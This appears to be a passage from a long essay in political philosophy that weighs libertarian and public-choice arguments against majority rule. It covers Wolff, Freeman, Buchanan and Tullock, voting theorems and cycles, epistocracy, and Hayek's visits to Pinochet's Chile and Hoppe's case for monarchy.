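### Wolff and the unanimous vote

Robert Paul Wolff's *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) reached an even stronger conclusion without relying on the idea of ownership. The state claims authority, the right to command and be obeyed. A robber with a gun has power but no authority. Each adult has a duty of autonomy, which is to work out what is right and act on that judgement. An autonomous passenger on a sinking ship may well obey the captain, because confusion would cost lives, but would do the same if another passenger had started giving the orders. Obeying only because the orders came from the captain would mean giving up autonomy. So if everyone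 has this duty, it seems that no state has authority over anyone.

Wolff found one exception, a direct democracy in which every citizen votes on every law and a single "no" defeats it. Citizens then obey only laws they have willed. Even people with opposed interests can do this, by agreeing unanimously to arbitration and then accepting a ruling that hurts them. Wolff thought some Israeli kibbutzim had come close to this system, but expected any such consensus to break down eventually.

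Majority rule fails the test because the minority must obey a law it rejected. A prior promise by everyone to accept the majority's decisions doesn't solve this. The promise is binding, but it is a promise to stop deciding for themselves, which Wolff calls "voluntary slavery". Electing representatives makes matters worse. If four issues allow three, four, two and three positions, there are 72 possible platforms, and a voter may need 72 candidates to find an exact match. Wolff proposed, more than half seriously, replacing Congress with voting machines attached to television sets, which would check thumbprints and take a national vote every Friday. Each week's losers would still have to obey laws they had voted against.

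This argument also condemns the minimal state, which most libertarians who borrow it want to keep. Wolff also concedes that giving up autonomy can be reasonable, as when a patient follows a doctor's course of treatment. If so, it may be reasonable to let a majority decide about drains and speed limits. Wolff would answer that the same reasons could justify obeying a kindly dictator, so they give democracy no special authority. That is true, but it doesn't show that anyone should stop obeying majorities. A rule of unanimity can also impose decisions on people who never accepted them. If one factory owner can veto a law against dumping waste in the river, the people downstream have to live with the dumping.

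### Freeman's objections

In *Illiberal Libertarians*, the philosopher Samuel Freeman (2001) attacks nearly every step of the self-ownership argument. He thinks "self-ownership" in the first premise is ambiguous. It may mean only that people have exclusive rights over their bodies, beliefs and movements. Liberals already accept these rights, which are enough to rule out the kidney lottery but imply nothing about income tax. To reach a conclusion about tax, libertarians need the stronger claim that people are literally their own property.

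But owners can sell their property. Nozick accepted that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery, and Freeman infers that the minimal state would then have to enforce the contract against a slave who had changed his mind. Freeman accepts that a couple may choose to live as master and servant as long as the servant can leave, but he objects to a law that makes courts and neighbours help force the servant to return.

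The Fraser Institute calls this criticism incautious, arguing that slavery is incompatible with inviolable rights. That defence is hard to reconcile with what Nozick wrote, and Schwember and Fuentes Caro read him as Freeman does. The economist Murray Rothbard had a better answer. He argued that people cannot transfer control of their own will and so cannot make a binding sale of themselves. That rules out the slave contract, but it also means that people do not own themselves in quite the way they own things they can sell.

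Freeman disputes the premise about labour and earnings, arguing that property presupposes public rules. Owning something means having certain rights to use, lend, sell and bequeath it, and these rights differ between legal systems. Under early common law, the holder of an entailed estate could not sell it, because it had to pass to the eldest surviving son. Similarly, a software engineer's earnings depend on the rules about copyright, company shares and non-compete clauses, so nobody can say what her labour is worth until such rules exist. A libertarian can reply that people recognised theft long before there were statutes. That is surely right about taking a coat off someone's back, but it is less convincing about infringing a patent.

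Freeman challenges the premise about claiming part of a person by examining what libertarians count as coercion. They call it coercion when the state collects a tax, but not when the police remove a trespasser, even though the taxpayer didn't consent to the tax and the trespasser didn't consent to the fence. They say the difference is that the trespasser had no right to be there. But then "coercion" just means force that violates someone's rights, so a ban on coercion can't show what those rights are. If the state is entitled to the tax, collecting it isn't coercion either.

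This does not refute libertarianism, because every political theory has to start from some view of rights. But it means that slogans about force and consent add nothing to the libertarian case, which has to rest on self-ownership and the claim that it extends to earnings.

Some libertarians defend a weaker version. The Mises Institute's *Liberty versus “Relational Egalitarianism”* reports the philosopher Richard Arneson's distinction between "hard" libertarians, who think these rights are absolute, and "soft" libertarians, who do not. A soft libertarian can refuse to enforce slave contracts. But the argument then shows only that a majority needs a very good reason to tax people, and sometimes it will have one.

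### Two libertarian replies

The economists Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela, in *Liberal Libertarians*, accept that Freeman's logic is valid but say he has mistaken absolute property and contract for liberty itself. In their view, private property and freedom of contract are necessary for a free society but not sufficient. A free society also needs general rules that apply to everyone, discriminate against nobody and give no one dominion over anyone else. This position is attractive, and it would clearly rule out slave contracts. But Boettke and Candela also hold that rights of property and contract depend partly on the political framework around them. If they are right, property can't provide the fixed standard outside politics that the argument against majorities requires.

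Walter Block (2011) makes no such concession in *Illiberal Libertarians*, a reply that reuses Freeman's title and adds "and a good thing too". He agrees that libertarianism is not a liberal view in Freeman's sense. In his view, it consists of a ban on starting force against a person or "his legitimately owned property", so redistribution is theft. Freeman compares libertarianism with feudalism, in which lords held political power by private contract. Block rejects the comparison because he thinks "private political power" is a contradiction in terms.

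Block's position is at least consistent, but what his principle forbids depends on what counts as "legitimately" owned. A social democrat could accept the ban and still argue that the 40 per cent due in tax was never legitimately the taxpayer's.

### Whether the last stage is still slavery

The most promising answer to Nozick's question is that the slavery ended between stages 8 and 9. Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, observes that people sometimes describe the right against slavery as a right to be subject only to one's own will. That would also be a right against democracy, since a citizen is subject mostly to the wills of other people. On his account, democracy is distinctive because the subjection is symmetrical, meaning that nobody has a legal power over others that they lack over him or her. At stage 9, all 10,001 people have the same vote and the same dues, so no single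 one of them is the master.

Each of the other 10,000 voters has exactly as little power over you as you have over them. Your vote decides the outcome only when the others tie, which would happen about once in 125 votes if they tossed coins and almost never if they leaned even modestly to one side.

Nozick anticipated this reply in the story about shares, where people tell themselves that when everyone owns everyone, nobody is owned. He was unconvinced, because a ban on mountain climbing still stops you from climbing even if it applies to everyone. Symmetry does seem to explain why stage 9 isn't slavery, but it doesn't yet explain why the others may take three-sevenths of your wages. Viehoff's *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* describes a common view that would fill this gap, on which citizens have a duty to obey at least some laws because an egalitarian procedure produced them.

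Another difference is that the 10,000 can vote on anything, including whether you smoke, whereas most democracies protect some rights from an ordinary majority. Christiano argues in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* that such limits need no separate justification, because the principle of public equality that gives each person an equal say also supports liberal rights. On this view, a majority that violates those rights undermines the basis of its own authority.

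Schwember and Fuentes Caro add that the tale leaves out public opinion, the need to defend laws with reasons that others could accept, and voters' power to remove their representatives. The objection about representatives is weak, because at stage 9 you vote on the rules yourself and so have more direct control than most real citizens.

The slave in the tale also never gets permission to leave for good. A citizen who can emigrate is in a very different position, although emigrants usually move to another state with taxes and elections. Together, equal votes, protected rights and an open border make the last stage different in kind from the first. Nozick is still right that having a vote doesn't turn a decision you opposed into your own choice.

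### Who owns the record

The self-ownership argument assumes that people know where one person's rights end and another's begin, but sometimes they disagree about this. Suppose a woman searches an online marketplace for a pregnancy test, reads three reviews and buys one. The marketplace records all of this and sells the record to an advertising firm.

She says the record is hers because it consists of her own actions. The marketplace says that its staff and machines made the record, and that she does not own it, just as a customer does not own a shopkeeper's memory. Both can appeal to self-ownership and the fruits of labour. Block's view of libel favours the marketplace, because he argues that nobody owns his or her reputation, which consists of other people's thoughts. By the same reasoning, she would not own what the marketplace knows about her. But a file differs somewhat from a thought,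 because a company can copy, sell and search it for decades.

A contract could settle the matter between the two of them, but it wouldn't bind the advertising firm's later customers, who never agreed to anything with her. Somebody also has to decide who owns the record by default where the contract doesn't cover the question.

A democrat would let a legislature decide, but Freeman argues that Nozick's minimal state cannot have one. This state is in effect a protection company. It has only the rights its clients handed over, and no client had the right to make rules for the neighbours. Freeman's example is a committee that limits how much the owners of a river bed may pollute or dam the river. The company might be strong enough to enforce the committee's rules, but it would have no authority to make them. Freeman draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's warning that a society which relies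 on custom alone, with no accepted way to change its rules, will be static.

Libertarians answer that courts and custom can make new rules without a legislature. During the California gold rush, for example, miners who needed water far from any stream worked out a rule that the first person to use the water had the better claim, and the state's supreme court adopted it in 1855. Courts have also created rights over personal information. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against a young woman whose portrait a flour company had printed on its posters without asking her. But three years later Georgia's supreme court ruled for a man whose picture had appeared in an insurance advertisement, and recognised a right to privacy that no statute mentioned.

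This shows that law can change without a parliament, but it is weaker evidence that people can do without public decisions. The miners often made their rules by majority vote at camp meetings. In New York, the legislature granted the right that the court had refused within a year of the refusal. When the Georgia judges recognised a right to privacy, they bound every advertiser in the state, none of whom had consented. Anyone who thinks a majority needs each person's consent to bind them should require the same of a court.

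Wolff's unanimous arbitration would meet that standard, but only if the woman, the marketplace and everyone who might later buy the file had agreed on the arbitrator. Otherwise each side enforces its own reading of its rights. Kant thought this was why justice needs a common public will. Schwember and Fuentes Caro see this as the point where Kant and Nozick disagree, since Nozick followed Locke in letting individuals enforce their own rights.

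A parliament that decides who controls the file is setting the boundary between two people's claims, and it is hard to see this as claiming to own either person. Nozick's complaint would be strong if the parliament ordered her to carry a tracking device so that there was more to record.

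## The argument from how majorities decide

A parliament may have the right to decide who controls the record of a pregnancy test and still decide badly. Its members may have heard only from advertising firms, and the people who elected them may not know that the vote took place. This complaint doesn't depend on a theory of self-ownership. It comes largely from public choice theory and concerns how votes turn into decisions, whereas Thiel complained mostly about what voters want.

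### The cost of losing and the cost of agreeing

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock ask which voting rule a self-interested person would pick before knowing which side she would be on in later votes. They compare two kinds of costs. External costs are those that other people's decisions impose on her, including laws that pass over her objection. Decision-making costs are the time and trouble of reaching agreement.

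Buchanan and Tullock's chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* starts from an extreme rule, under which any resident can order the town to mend a road at public expense. Everyone orders repairs to their own street because the neighbours pay most of the bill, and the town spends far too much on roads. As the rule requires more people to agree, fewer decisions go against any one resident, and under unanimity none can. But unanimity also makes every voter's consent essential, so each can demand the whole benefit of a deal in return for agreeing. Many worthwhile deals then never happen, which Buchanan and Tullock also count as a drawback. If only the effort of deciding mattered, the best rule would be to obey one person, as they concede in *The Costs of Decision-Making*.

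This example uses invented numbers to show how the two costs determine the best voting rule. Let x be the share of voters who must agree. Suppose a person's cost from losing votes is 100(1 − x)² and her cost from bargaining is 50x². As x rises, the first cost falls at a rate of 200(1 − x) and the second rises at a rate of 100x. Her total cost is lowest when these rates are equal, which happens when x is two-thirds. The total is then about 33, compared with 37.5 under simple majority and 50 under unanimity. If both costs have a weight of 100, the best x is one half. If losing has nine times the weight of bargaining, the best x is nine-tenths.

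Buchanan and Tullock think decisions that change property rights should require near-unanimous agreement. A town that wants to change the permitted use of a plot, for example, might need the consent of nearly all the owners nearby. They expect people to accept a lower threshold for schools, fire safety and mosquito control. They see nothing special about simple majority, and doubt that requiring 51 per cent of voters to agree is much better than requiring 49 per cent.

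On that last point they go too far. If 49 per cent could pass a law, a different 49 per cent could then repeal it. Half is the dividing line because two opposed groups can't both have more than half the votes. Any higher threshold favours people who want to keep things as they are, who are not always the vulnerable ones. *When Should the Majority Rule?* notes that supermajority rules such as the filibuster, which lets a minority of American senators block a bill, protect the interests of legislative minorities but arguably not their rights. For decades southern senators used the filibuster against civil rights bills.

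The political scientist Douglas Rae started from similar uncertainty about the future and arrived at majority rule. Taylor (1969) proved his result in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*. The Rae-Taylor theorem says that if each voter is as likely to want a change as not, and voters' views are independent, no rule gives people their way more often than majority rule, whatever the size of the group. With three voters, for example, a voter loses under majority rule only when both of the others disagree with her, so she gets her way 75 per cent of the time. If the change needs all three votes, she always gets her way when she opposes it but only a quarter of the time when she wants it, which averages 62.5 per cent. Straffin (1977), in *Majority rule and general decision rules*, proved a related result, that majority rule makes a group's decisions as responsive as possible, on average, to its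 members' preferences.

Rae's answer differs from Buchanan and Tullock's because he counts an unwanted change and a blocked change as equally bad. In the three-person case, majority rule gives each voter a one in eight chance of suffering a change she opposed and a one in eight chance of missing a change she wanted. Unanimity removes the first risk but raises the second to three in eight. Unanimity is therefore better only if an unwanted change hurts more than twice as much as a missed one. That is plausible if she could lose her house in the vote, but not if the vote concerns a bus timetable.

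The theorem has other limits. The advantage of majority rule shrinks as the group grows, and with 101 voters the two figures are about 54 and 50 per cent. *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2010) found that another rule can be better for everyone when voters' preferences are correlated. The theorem also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. If two neighbours would each gain 1 from silencing a trumpet player who would lose 10, majority rule gives the wrong result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed that total welfare is highest when each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's stake. But nobody can measure stakes directly, and people would exaggerate theirs if doing so gave their votes more weight.

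Buchanan and Tullock's model assumes that people can't predict which coalitions they will belong to, and they acknowledge that it has little relevance to a society with a sharp racial, religious or class divide. This limit also affects their advice about property, because someone who owns almost nothing can predict quite well how she will vote on inheritance tax, and has little reason to accept a rule that lets a tenth of the voters block it.

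### Trading votes

Legislators can trade votes, giving up their vote on one issue to win support on another they care about more. This partly makes up for each legislator having one vote per issue, however strongly they feel, but it also lets a majority make everyone else pay for what it wants.

Suppose a country has three equal districts, each with one vote, and two possible projects. Each project gives a different district a benefit of 10 and costs every district 4 in tax. Each costs 12 in total, so neither is worth building, and each would lose a separate vote two to one. But districts 1 and 2 can agree to support each other's project. The figures, again invented, show each district's net gain.

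| | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| District 1's project only | 6 | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| Both projects | 2 | 2 | −8 | −4 |

The two trading districts gain 2 each, the third loses 8, and the country as a whole loses 4. The two gain because they pay only two-thirds of the cost. They will trade whenever each project is worth more than 8 to its own district, even though a project worth less than 12 is wasteful.

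In *Simple Majority Voting*, Buchanan and Tullock tell the same story about a hundred farmers whose township mends local roads out of a general tax. Only four or five farmers depend on each road, so if everyone votes selfishly on each road separately, no road gets mended. If they trade votes, every road gets mended to a higher standard than is worth the money. Each farmer needs 51 votes for a bargain and considers only the repairs in his own bargains, forgetting that he will also pay for the bargains others make without him. A farmer who votes on principle, supporting only the repairs he would think reasonable on any road, pays for everyone else's road and never gets his own mended.

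Vote trading can also do good. If each project in the table were worth 13 to its district, each would still lose a separate vote two to one, but a trade would pass both and leave the country better off by 2. Trading also protects minorities who feel strongly. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a national referendum on denying Southern Democrats free radio time. The measure might pass with lukewarm support, but they think Congress would never pass it, because the Southern Democrats there would offer their votes on other bills to stop it.

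If the problem is that outsiders share the cost, a country can change who pays and keep the same voting rule. A district that had to pay the full cost of 12 itself would not build something worth 10. Buchanan and Tullock accept that user charges and taxes on the people who benefit can achieve much of what a higher threshold would. This solution does not work for poor relief, which is meant to be paid for by people other than those who receive it.

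### What voters know

A voter can see what her own road costs, but most of what a government does is harder to follow, and she has little reason to try. If she has one chance in a million of deciding an election, and the better party would be worth $5,000 to her, then working out which party is better is worth half a cent to her on average. The economist Anthony Downs made this argument in 1957, and it later became known as rational ignorance.

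Organised groups can exploit voters' ignorance of policy. A tariff might cost 100 million shoppers $10 each and bring 5,000 growers $150,000 each. The shoppers would lose $1 billion in total, while the growers would gain only $750 million. But a shopper has little reason to study tariffs to save $10, while the growers have good reason to pay for a lobbyist.

The half-cent calculation assumes that voters care only about themselves. If the better party would be worth $100 to each of 10 million people, the same one-in-a-million chance is worth $1,000 to a voter who cares about all of them equally, which justifies an evening's reading. Many people do vote for what they think is good for the country, but it is less clear whether they put in the work to find out what that is.

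Voters' ignorance alone might not do much damage to majority decisions. Suppose 90 voters in 100 know nothing and choose at random between two answers, while the other ten know the right one. The 90 split about evenly, so the ten decide the result. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that voters' mistakes don't cancel out like this because they tend to go in the same direction. If 60 per cent of the 90 choose the wrong answer, it wins by 54 votes to 46.

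Caplan's main evidence is a 1996 survey that put the same questions to about 1,500 members of the American public and 250 economists. The public was much more likely than the economists to blame the country's economic troubles on foreign aid and immigration, for example. Most of the gap remained after he adjusted for income, job security and political views, which suggests that well-paid economists were not simply defending their own interests. He thinks people indulge comforting beliefs when being wrong has no consequences for them, as is almost always the case when they vote. Somin compares committed partisans to sports fans, who follow the game closely but judge every foul in favour of their own team. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several studies of this kind of motivated reasoning.

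This evidence is strong on questions that economists have studied and much weaker elsewhere. Economists have no special knowledge of how much growth a country should give up for security, and they also sometimes make the same mistakes as one another. In the 2010s, research on American towns whose industries competed with Chinese imports found that job losses lasted far longer than most economists had expected.

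Defenders of democracy also point out that voters can manage without much knowledge. Voters can tell roughly what a party will do from its name, and anyone can notice a disaster. Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Hungry people do not need to understand grain markets to vote out a government that let them starve. Voters are less reliable when the cause of a problem is hard to trace. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels found that Americans have punished governments for droughts and floods.

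A more ambitious defence relies on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their judgements are independent, then a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and the chance of a correct decision approaches certainty as the group grows. Three people who are each right 60 per cent of the time reach the right majority decision 64.8 per cent of the time. With 10,000 voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time, the figure is about 97.7 per cent. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 99.97 per cent for this case, but that would take nearly 30,000 voters.)

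The theorem does not rebut Caplan if he is right about the facts. With 10,000 voters who are each right 49 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 2.3 per cent of the time, and a larger electorate makes it right even less often.

Voters' judgements are also far from independent. Suppose each of the 10,000 voters repeats the opinion of one of nine equally popular commentators, who are each right 51 per cent of the time. The vote is then equivalent to a vote among nine people, and the majority's chance of being right falls from 97.7 to about 52.5 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why this is hard to fix. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other's votes, but they still see the same evidence, so a witness who lies convincingly will mislead almost all of them. It concludes that large groups are not infallible, but plausibly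 still do better than small ones. Even that applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether a ministry hid a report. The question of whether the top rate of tax should be 40 per cent may not have one.

### More power for the competent

If some people are right more often than others, counting everyone's vote equally seems wasteful. In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, Shapley and Grofman worked out which weights give a group the best chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly when its members judge independently. Someone who is right with probability p should have a vote weighted in proportion to the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A person who is right nine times in ten should outvote five people who are each right six times in ten, but not six of them. Someone who is right only half the time should have no vote.

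The philosopher Jason Brennan makes the moral case in *Against Democracy* (2016). A man has a grievance if a jury convicts him after ignoring the evidence, or because it dislikes his face, even if the jurors followed every procedure. They had power over his life and a duty to use it competently. Brennan thinks voters have similar power over everyone else, so people have a right not to live under the decisions of an incompetent electorate. He proposes trying epistocracy, which gives more political power to people with more political knowledge. One version, which John Stuart Mill proposed in 1861, gives everyone a vote and better-educated people extra votes. Another would require voters to pass a test of basic facts.

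David Estlund, who coined the word "epistocracy", denies that knowing better gives anyone the right to rule. He also objects that any test of competence will probably select people from similar backgrounds, who share biases that the test can't detect. A quiz on central banking favours graduates, while one on how to appeal against a refused benefit claim would favour the poor, and it isn't obvious which better prepares someone to judge welfare policy. Officials can also abuse such tests, as they did in the American South, where they used literacy tests to keep black citizens off the electoral register and often decided for themselves who had passed.

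Brennan replies that past abuse of a test does not show that every test is unfair, just as rigged elections do not discredit elections in general. To deal with skewed backgrounds, he suggests that everyone could vote, state their age, income, race and so on, and take a short quiz. Statisticians would then estimate how the whole public, with its actual mix of backgrounds, would have voted if everyone had scored full marks. He would let voters choose what the quiz covers, because people can often describe competence without having it, as most patients can say what makes a good doctor.

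This would reduce the demographic problem, but somebody would still have to write the questions and choose the statistical model, and every party would want to control who did. Officials can count equal votes in front of witnesses from both sides, but almost nobody could check an estimate of how a better-informed public would have voted, so a losing party would have little reason to accept it. Brennan's argument from the jury shows that incompetent rule wrongs people, but acting on that argument requires a safe way to identify the competent, which no country has found.

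### Cycles and the popular will

Even well-informed voters can produce majorities that contradict each other. Suppose three councillors must decide what to build on an empty site.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor A | Park | Clinic | Car park |
| Councillor B | Clinic | Car park | Park |
| Councillor C | Car park | Park | Clinic |

A and C prefer the park to the clinic, A and B prefer the clinic to the car park, and B and C prefer the car park to the park. Whatever the council builds, two of the three would rather have something else. If the chair puts two options to a vote and then sets the winner against the third, the last option to enter wins. A chair who wants the car park can get it by starting with the park against the clinic. But Councillor A could foresee this and vote for the clinic in the first round. The clinic would then beat the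 car park, and A would get their second choice instead of their third.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem extends beyond majority rule. With three or more options, no method of combining voters' rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, including that no voter is a dictator. The political scientist William Riker concluded in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982) that election results do not express a popular will, because there may be no such will. He thought voting was still useful for removing officials but gave the winners no mandate.

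Gerry Mackie is Riker's best-known critic, but an example in his *Democracy Defended* helps Riker's case by showing how the same preferences can produce three different winners under different voting rules. Of 100 voters, 40 rank the candidates A, B, C, 35 rank them C, B, A, and 25 rank them B, C, A. If the candidate with the most first choices wins, A wins. If the two leaders go to a run-off, C wins by 60 to 40. If the candidates are compared in pairs, B wins, because a majority prefers B to each of the others.

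There is no cycle here, though. B is what voting theorists call the Condorcet winner, and has the best claim to be the public's choice. The example is a good argument against some electoral systems, but it doesn't show that the voters have no collective preference.

Mackie's main reply to Riker is that real cycles are very rare. If all rankings were equally likely, three voters choosing among three options would produce a cycle one time in 18, and the risk would rise with more voters and more options, but political opinions are not random. If the options are tax rates of 20, 30 and 40 per cent, hardly anyone ranks 30 last, because people who want a high tax prefer 30 to 20 and people who want a low one prefer 30 to 40. If no one ranks 30 last, a cycle cannot occur, and the middle voter's favourite rate beats each of the others.

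Later data support Mackie. *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox* examined 253 electoral polls from 59 countries and found no robust evidence of a cycle in any of them. *BallotRank* (2026) reports that 536 of 538 American ranked-choice elections had a Condorcet winner. Condorcet winners were less common outside politics. About 74 per cent of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service had one, and *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found a clear Condorcet winner in 37 per cent of its rankings of cities, which people can judge in many unrelated ways.

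According to *New dimensions* (Mackie, 2009), Riker eventually conceded that cycles rarely arise unless someone deliberately creates them. He argued that losing politicians do this by raising a new issue that splits the winning side, and his main example was slavery in American politics before the Civil War. Mackie also disputes that history in *Is Democracy Impossible?*.

The evidence from elections doesn't settle what happens inside a parliament that is dividing money. Majority votes among the three districts on their two projects form a cycle. Districts 1 and 2 prefer both projects to neither. District 3 can then offer to support district 1's project alone, which districts 1 and 3 both prefer to funding both projects. But districts 2 and 3 prefer neither project to district 1's alone, which leads back to the start. The same problem arises whenever three parties divide a fixed sum by majority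 vote, because whoever gets least can always make one of the others a better offer.

It is less clear that this should worry a democrat. Ingham (2013) thinks Mackie greatly overstates the case against Riker's premise, but also that cycles imply nearly the opposite of what Riker believed. The political scientist Nicholas Miller had already given one reason to welcome cycles, which is that they let the losers break up the winning coalition later. If he is right, cycles help provide the shifting coalitions that Buchanan and Tullock's model requires, and the minorities in most danger are those facing a majority that never splits.

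### Markets, founders and experts

These faults count against majority rule only if some alternative avoids them. A market often does. Someone who buys a bad phone has to live with it, so she has more reason to read the reviews than to study a manifesto. A market also lets people disagree without anyone losing, since one shopper can buy a red coat and another a blue one. But these advantages disappear when choices affect other people. One of Buchanan and Tullock's own examples of an external cost is a private factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' laundry. Market choices don't always reward careful study, either. Hardly anyone reads a social network's terms of service, because one user's refusal won't change them, and voters stay ignorant for the same reason.

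A founder who controls most of the votes in a company can decide quickly, without any risk of a voting cycle. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, this minimises the cost of deciding but leaves everyone else exposed to the founder's mistakes. Founders have money at stake, which makes them careful about errors that lose customers, but not necessarily about harm to people who were never customers. Success with a payments company is also weak evidence of good judgement about political speech, just as a legislator's skill at winning elections is weak evidence of understanding software. Even a founder with better judgement than most people may be right less often than a small group. If seven people judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, their majority will be right slightly more often than one person who is right 70 per cent of the time.

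Experts are more reliable within their field, but they often share training, data and employers, so ten of them may amount to only two or three independent opinions. Boards, courts and scientific panels also usually combine their members' views by voting, so Arrow's theorem applies to them too, and a chair can arrange the order of votes as easily as in a town council.

Voters can use expert knowledge without giving experts extra votes. In Britain, the elected government sets the inflation target, the Bank of England chooses the interest rate, and parliament can change the arrangement. That works because most people agree that very high inflation is bad and disagree mainly about how to prevent it. It would work less well for the pregnancy-test record, where people disagree about how much privacy to give up for cheaper services.

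## Whether liberty is safer without democracy

Voters can be ignorant and legislators can trade favours at other people's expense, but liberty might still be less safe without democracy. To show that another regime would protect it better, a critic has to compare real parliaments with real kings and generals, because an imaginary dictator can be as liberal as the critic likes.

Friedrich Hayek hoped that a temporary dictator might set up a limited government and then give up power. The economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe argued that if people must have a state, they are better off with a permanent ruler who owns it.

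### Hayek in Chile

Chile had a long record of stable elected government when Salvador Allende, a Marxist, won the presidency in 1970 with 36.2 per cent of the vote. His government took over most of the banks and large estates, and printed money to pay for its programmes. Caldwell and Montes (2014), in *Friedrich Hayek and his Visits to Chile*, put inflation in 1973 at 606 per cent. On 11 September that year the armed forces bombed the presidential palace and seized power, and General Augusto Pinochet ruled for almost seventeen years.

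The junta closed Congress and persecuted anyone linked to the left. According to official reports, 3,197 people were killed or went missing. At least 40,000 were imprisoned for political reasons, most of whom were ill-treated or tortured, and some 200,000 went into exile. Meanwhile a group of economists, many trained at the University of Chicago, lifted price controls, sold state firms and cut most tariffs to 10 per cent.

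Hayek first visited Chile in November 1977 to receive an honorary degree. A former student had written to warn him about the regime's abuses. He spent about twenty minutes with Pinochet and told reporters that they had discussed limited democracy. Afterwards he had his secretary send Pinochet a chapter he had written on a model constitution, in which one elected chamber makes general rules and a second governs within them. He also praised Chile's economic reforms as an example to the world, but he never spoke out against the killings and torture.

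In August 1978 Hayek wrote to *The Times* that he had not found "a single person even in much maligned Chile" who denied that personal freedom was much greater under Pinochet than under Allende. One critic replied that dissenters would be hard to find if they had all been killed. Hayek's observation is worthless as evidence, because his hosts supported the regime and the people most likely to disagree were in prison, abroad or afraid to speak. In the same letter he claimed that Athenians had more personal liberty under the Thirty Tyrants than under the democracy that executed Socrates. His friend Karl Popper had estimated that the Thirty killed about 1,500 citizens, roughly 8 per cent of the total, in eight months.

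Hayek returned in April 1981, and the newspaper *El Mercurio* published two long interviews with him that month. He said he opposed dictatorship as a lasting institution, but that when a government has collapsed and nobody recognises any rules, someone may need almost absolute power to create rules that prevent absolute power later. He added, "I personally prefer a liberal dictator to a democratic government lacking liberalism."

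Many people would agree with Hayek if those were the only two choices, but a country that accepts a dictator finds out only afterwards whether he is liberal. Hayek nearly conceded this in the second interview, where he admitted that a dictatorship probably would not limit itself and that very few individuals can be trusted to limit their own power. One of his examples of a successful transition was Konrad Adenauer, the first chancellor of West Germany, who had won an election and answered to a parliament. Chile was not a liberal dictatorship in Hayek's own sense. He defined liberty as the absence of coercion, under general rules that people can know in advance, and Chile's secret police did not follow such rules when they made people disappear.

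### What critics and defenders make of the visits

The economist Nicholas Kaldor wrote in 1978 that Hayek, taken literally, was making a fascist dictatorship the precondition of a free society. Later critics, including Naomi Klein, Greg Grandin and Corey Robin, present him as an admirer of Pinochet's regime in Chile. They get some details wrong. Caldwell and Montes found no evidence that Hayek chose Chile for a 1981 meeting of the Mont Pèlerin Society, the association of liberals he had founded, and little evidence that he influenced the Chilean constitution of 1980. Two of his Chilean hosts did propose an autocratic government with limited suffrage, which they believed was a Hayekian idea, but Pinochet's advisory council rejected it by 13 to 2.

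Some of Hayek's defenders blame his age. Caldwell and Montes doubt this, because Hayek had been writing similar things about democracy for at least twenty years. They conjecture that he kept silent out of loyalty to his hosts and distrust of the Western press, and that he hoped to steer dictators towards limited democracy. They also disclose that Caldwell edits Hayek's collected works and that Montes sits on the council of a Chilean think tank where Hayek was honorary president.

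A defender can point out that the transition Hayek hoped for did happen. The 1980 constitution required a plebiscite in 1988 on giving Pinochet eight more years. About 55 per cent voted no, and he handed over power in March 1990. The constitution did bind him in the end, but voters removed him after he had campaigned to stay.

The economic argument for the dictatorship is also weaker than it looked in 1981. Growth had averaged 7.3 per cent a year since 1975, but output fell by about 14 per cent in 1982, after the government pegged the peso to the dollar and left the banks poorly regulated. The elected governments that followed Pinochet kept the market economy, so Chilean voters threatened it less than defenders of a transitional dictator assume.

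In a 1982 letter to Hayek, Margaret Thatcher praised Chile's economic reforms but said some of the measures used there would be "quite unacceptable" in Britain, where reform needed consent and would take longer. She later privatised much of British industry and won two more elections.

### Hoppe's king

Hoppe (1995), in *The Political Economy of Monarchy and Democracy*, compares a hereditary monarch to the owner of an estate and an elected politician to its temporary caretaker. He argues that a king who ruins the country destroys his children's inheritance, whereas a president, who cannot sell or bequeath the office, has a strong incentive to use up what he can while he holds it.

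Suppose, for example, that a ruler can collect 20 a year in tax for ever, or 50 a year for four years, after which the economy collapses. With interest at 5 per cent, the endless income is worth 400 today and the four years of 50 are worth less than 200. A king who expects to keep the income therefore takes 20 a year. A caretaker with a single four-year term would collect 200 in total by taking 50 a year and only 80 by taking 20, so he has reason to take 50.

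Hoppe adds that subjects resist a king because they can never become one. When anybody may enter government, people stop seeing it as something separate from themselves and tolerate more from it.

For evidence he turns to the growth of the state. European rulers rarely took more than 5 to 8 per cent of national income before the later nineteenth century. Government spending was typically no more than 10 per cent of output in 1914, then rose to between 20 and 30 per cent in the 1920s and 1930s, and to about 50 per cent by the mid-1970s. (None of this makes Hoppe a royalist. Kinsella (2009), in *Hoppe is not a monarchist*, stresses that he considers monarchy and democracy two defective systems and would prefer to have no state.)

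The growth is real, but Hoppe's own figures make it hard to blame on elections. He cites Britain's national debt, which fell from £900 million in 1815 to below £700 million in 1914, as a typical case of royal prudence. But he also says that Britain was the only major European monarchy in which parliament held supreme power, and that its electorate grew from about 500,000 to 6 million between 1815 and 1884. So by his own definitions, caretakers reduced the debt while the electorate was expanding.

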